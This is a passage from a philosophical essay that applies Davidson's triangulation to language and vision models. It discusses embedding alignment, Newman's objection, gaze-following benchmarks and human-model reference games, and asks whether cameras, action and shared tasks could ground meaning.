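This is strong evidence that the text-only model's arrangement of animal words is much like the arrangement in models that process pictures. But the researchers had to start with a list of matching words or class names, and the classifiers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen. So people supplied both the first matches and the groupings, which Davidson would say is their usual part in fixing what words are about.

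### Four hues and four words

Suppose a text-only model places "red", "yellow", "green" and "blue" at equal distances around a circle, in that order, and the four hues are arranged the same way. You don't know which word names which hue, and you try to match them using only the distances. You can pair "red" with any of the four hues. "Yellow" must then go with one of the two hues next to the one you chose, and these two choices determine the rest. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible pairings preserve every distance. One of them matches "red" with green and "green" with red, but pairs "yellow" and "blue" correctly.

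Less regular arrangements allow fewer pairings of hues with words. If the hues and words are at 0, 60, 120 and 240 degrees, only two pairings preserve the distances. If they are at 0, 50, 120 and 230 degrees, every pair is a different distance apart, and only one pairing works. The relations among real things are complicated enough that their structure could rule out many pairings of words with things. This is how someone who already knows about the world can decipher an ancient script.

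A little pointing also helps. In the regular case, if someone shows you which hue is red, two pairings remain. If she also shows you yellow, only one remains. Green would not have helped, because it is opposite red in both pairings. Balestriero and LeCun prove a general version of this. Simple statistics about the text and the images, such as averages and correlations, don't determine which rotation relates the two arrangements. In their idealized setting, an arrangement with *k* dimensions needs *k* matched pairs that don't duplicate one another's information as red and green do.

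They also report that finer structure can reveal the rotation without any matched pairs. Using only unpaired pictures and captions, a method of this kind put the right label among its first five choices out of 100 for 64% of pictures, compared with 5% for guessing. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined a similar test of a system trained on English text and unlabelled photographs, and thought it obviously unfair to ask the system questions about a photograph. The result suggests that text and pictures contain more clues to each other than Bender and Koller supposed. But the text model didn't find the match on its own, because researchers gave a matching program pictures and captions about the same sorts of thing.

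An older objection concerns the choice of what to match. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they or the relations are like. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. If a relation *R* holds among some words, we can give the same structure to any other collection with the same number of members. We pair each word *x* with a different member *f*(*x*), and say that a relation *S* holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *R* holds between *x* and *y*. For example, we could pair four colour words with a lemon, a key, a clock and a salt cellar. If the words "red" and "yellow" are 50 degrees apart, we define the lemon and the key as 50 degrees apart too. So even an irregular arrangement of colour words, which fits the hues in only one way, also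 fits these four objects.

The usual reply to Newman's objection is that some relations are better candidates than others. Similarity in hue is a natural relation, while the one among the things on the shelf exists only because someone made a list. David Lewis defended a well-known version of this reply. Søgaard gives two other reasons why the objection doesn't apply to language models. The way of measuring distance between their vectors is fixed in advance, and the relations among the vectors correspond to ones we can recognize, such as distance in time or one thing being a kind of another. The first reason doesn't help much, because Newman can leave the words as they are and invent the relation among the things. Søgaard's case therefore depends mainly on the second, which raises a question like the one Davidson asked Burge about patterns of light. Davidson asked for whom the patterns were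 complicated, and here we would have to ask for whom a relation is recognizable.

Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but they look rather alike to us, so we can arrange hues in a circle even though their wavelengths form a line. The circle depends on human eyes, and an animal with different receptors might find another arrangement just as natural and match our colour words to the wrong things. The agreement between text and image models is some evidence that categories such as dogs and elephants are less specific to humans than hues are, although the image models learned from photographs that people chose to take.

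Even perfectly natural relations can't always determine what a word refers to. H2O and XYZ are both natural kinds of liquid, and "water" is related to other words in the same way in the libraries of Earth and Twin Earth. We would have to know which planet a model's books came from to find out which liquid its word "water" refers to.

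## Would cameras, bodies and shared tasks be enough?

Davidson never ruled out a thinking machine, so we can ask what would have to be added to a text-only model for it to think. Engineers now train models on pictures, connect them to cameras, let them act and have them work with people, and each of these supplies something that text alone doesn't.

### Pictures with captions

A common way to train a model on pictures is to cut each image into small patches, turn the patches into vectors and feed them to the network along with the caption. The network learns to predict the caption as it would any other text. If a picture shows a mouse under a chair, the picture has caused both the caption writer's words and a change in the model's weights. So the model acquires a history of contact with pictures. It also gets matched pairs of words and images, which a text-only model lacks.

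But Ludwig's point about television applies here too. The mouse, the light that entered the camera and the image file are all common causes of the caption and the model's response, and the file is the nearest. Nothing the model does will change a photograph, whereas a child can see the other side of a table by walking round it. The person who wrote the caption did so for other readers, perhaps years earlier, and doesn't respond to anything the model says.

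### A live camera

Suppose Ana points her phone's camera behind the chair and says, "There's a mouse." A model that receives the video can answer that it looks more like a rolled-up sock. The sock affects the model directly and not only through Ana's description, so the model can correct her about something they can both see. This is the biggest step from a text-only model towards Davidson's triangle.

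It helps only if the model picks out roughly what Ana does. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time on repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

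The 73% figure doesn't measure how often models misperceive things, because Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already failed. The kind of mistake also matters. The five best models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. If someone miscounts the mugs and then gets the number right, an interpreter has no reason to think that "mug" means something else to her. A mistake that follows a pattern is more worrying because it may mean the model is responding to something different.

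### Acting on things

An agent that presses a button on a screen and gets an error message has found something out by acting, and so has a robot that reaches for a mug and knocks it over. Verheggen would say that the robot faces no problem of distance, because it can move round things and touch them. The robot can also discover that its expectations were wrong without anyone telling it, as Arthur did with his metal.

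Action doesn't settle width so easily. Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that steers round chair legs and detects streaks of dirt. Quandt doubts that it would have the concept of dirt even if it announced "dirt" whenever it sucked some up, because it doesn't distinguish soil from crumbs or fur. Quandt also thinks that more sensitive sensors wouldn't give it the concept.

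Now suppose its owner says, "That isn't dirt, it's the rug's fringe", and the robot stops trying to suck up fringes. She is correcting the robot as the father corrected his child for calling a piano a table. For the correction to work, the robot has to notice what she is attending to, connect her words with it and retain what she told it. Researchers have tested models on each of these abilities, though mostly with pictures rather than robots.

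### Following someone's eyes

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person looking at one of two, three or four objects on a table. They asked models which object it was. The table shows how often people and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, answered correctly when the person in the photograph held his or her head naturally. (The people saw a separate set of photographs of about the same difficulty.)

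| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In other photographs, the man kept his head still and moved only his eyes. When there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object his head pointed at more often than the one he was looking at, and sharper images didn't help.

This is a practical form of Davidson's problem of width. Suppose that people's heads and eyes point at the same thing in 95 of every 100 photographs on the internet. A model that follows heads will be right about those 95, and we can tell that it isn't following eyes only from the other five. Zhang and colleagues also think the training data are the most likely cause. When they trained a specialised gaze model on some of their own photographs, its accuracy rose from about 16% to 34% in cases where head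 and eyes pointed at different things.

Newer models do better on ordinary photographs, where the direction of the head is usually a good guide to where someone is looking. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged the direction of a person's gaze by 16.4 degrees on average and GPT-5.4 by 22.4, compared with 11 for a specialised model. They also tested whether the models could tell if two people in a picture were attending to the same thing. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the two general models scored about 0.72 and the specialised one 0.82.

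But a model that recognizes shared attention between two people is, like the sailor with the telescope, observing them without sharing attention with either. To take part, it would have to use a partner's gaze to work out what she is talking about, and she would have to respond to what it does next.

### Agreeing on what to call things

Psychologists study this kind of cooperation with reference games. One player describes an object that has no ordinary name, and the other has to pick it out. When two people play several rounds with the same objects, they usually shorten a description such as "the one that looks like an ice skater with one arm up" to "ice skater".

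Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs of players describe ten figures made of simple shapes, five times each. The players took turns describing a figure and choosing the one their partner described, and learned after each turn whether the choice was right. The AI player was GPT-5, and the people didn't know whether their partner was human.

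| Pair | Correct choices, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block | Descriptions that used only an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 5% |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end | 24% |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies began badly but ended up better than pairs of people, which shows that the copies could settle on a shared referent. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 never caught up. People tended to say what a figure looked like, while GPT-5 tended to list its triangles and squares. In a second experiment, GPT-5 was told to use short analogies. Its messages became as short as a person's, but the mixed pairs still chose the right figure less often than pairs of people did. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. Davidson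 similarly required other speakers to be "enough like oneself".

A harder game gave a different result for pairs of models. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 89 pairs match pictures of twelve baskets over four rounds. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people but fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round, partly because the model sometimes described them in the wrong order. It also added new details to descriptions that had already worked. One human player, by contrast, relied on a partner's memory by calling a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which only someone who had been there could understand.

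GPT-5.2 also failed to shorten its descriptions, but this is less informative, because two speakers who always used sixty words could still be talking about the same object. Talking also takes people effort, which gives them a reason to be brief that models lack. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with baskets, reports that pairs of models became much briefer when told firmly to use few words, but not when told only to be informative and concise. Pairs of GPT-5.5 became briefer under the firm instruction and still matched 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round.

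A better test is whether a player's words depend on who the partner is. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 pairs of people in a similar game. The researchers then made artificial pairs by matching one pair's description of a figure with another pair's description of the same figure at a similar stage. People's words overlapped much more with those of their real partners than with those of their artificial partners. The study detected no such difference for GPT-5, so the copies would have chosen much the same words with any other copy.

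This weakens the case for counting two copies as the two creatures Davidson requires. Asking another copy of the same model for a second opinion can look like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true, as a man does in Wittgenstein's example. But unlike copies of a newspaper, copies of GPT-5 corrected their misunderstandings of each other, which occurred almost half the time in the first block of the game with ten figures. Models from different companies make a better test, but the few trials of them in the basket game went badly. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to Claude Opus 4.5, they matched 25% in the first round and 8% in the last.

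### Does a long conversation count as a past?

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment, a game in which a model invents a private language and then uses it to identify pictures. The receiving model's prompt contains the language and a statement that the model invented it earlier. The model doesn't need to remember inventing it, and a fresh copy given the same prompt would be in the same position.

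It is unclear how a deployed model could acquire a history. When Swampman sees houses and talks to people, its brain changes. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so its only record of a conversation is its input. In their follow-up with baskets, Zeng and colleagues therefore gave the models the pictures and dialogue from every previous round again.

The record's being outside the weights is not enough reason to dismiss this. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memories. Otto has still been to the places he wrote about. If a model's input contains video of a mouse that it and Ana discussed an hour ago, the mouse is a cause of the model's current output about it. If contact with things is all Swampman needs, as Davidson's footnote suggests, a long conversation of this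 kind could be enough.

However, this past disappears when the conversation ends. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the model is no more experienced after a thousand conversations than after one. Stored memory helps only if it keeps the right things. Many systems save short written notes, and a note such as "Ana had a mouse behind her chair" leaves the model in the same position as a text-only model, with a description of a mouse it can no longer see.

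Davidson's stricter statement, that a thinking object must have learned a great deal, suggests looking at continued training, where the evidence is more encouraging. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), a model learned to describe things by playing with artificial listeners that estimated where someone searching for the thing would look. Its success rate with human listeners then rose from 75.2% to as much as 80%, while its descriptions shrank from about 15 words to four. Something like a listener's reaction to a shared scene had made a lasting change to how the model used words.

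Ordinary post-training can come closer still. When a rater looks at a picture and gives a model's description of it a low score, the picture has affected them both, and her response changes the model's weights. This is much more like the father and the table than rating an answer about mice is, because the model has also received the picture it describes. But the model can't observe the rater. Later, when Ana talks to the finished model about what her camera shows, it has a partner who can answer back, but the conversation doesn't change its weights. A child gets a responsive partner and lasting learning from the same conversation. Davidson's account doesn't clearly require the two to occur together, and developers could bring them closer by training a model on records of its own shared tasks.

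### Quandt's human-machine teams

If the requirements can come in parts, perhaps a machine can meet them to some degree. Quandt proposes triangulation as a model for teams of people and machines, and uses the word "convergence" for when a machine takes its partner's responses into account in responding to things. The more the machine does this, the closer the team comes to acting together, and we can study how close it comes without first deciding whether the machine has a mind. Quandt still holds that acting together in the full sense requires beliefs, intentions and language.

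Emptying a cup of grease and refilling a mug with coffee are different tasks, though a robot might make many of the same movements in both. Quandt expects that a machine working from a catalogue of separate tasks will fail in unfamiliar situations, and that one able to respond to what its partner is doing with the cup will cope better.

The weak point is Quandt's measure of convergence. People tend to treat a machine's behaviour as intentional until something goes wrong, and Quandt suggests measuring how far they do this with a given machine. But in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, the instructions to use short analogies raised the share of players who took GPT-5 for a person from 12% to 59%, while the pairs' accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs. People can therefore become much more likely to see a mind in their partner without the pair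 getting much better at picking out the same thing.

It would be better to measure whether the partners choose the same object and can recover from a misunderstanding. These measures show degrees of success at a task, which are different from the degrees of thought that Davidson saw in a growing child. If a person and a model pick the right figure three quarters as often as two people do, they are worse at the game, but we can't conclude that the model has three quarters of a belief about that figure.
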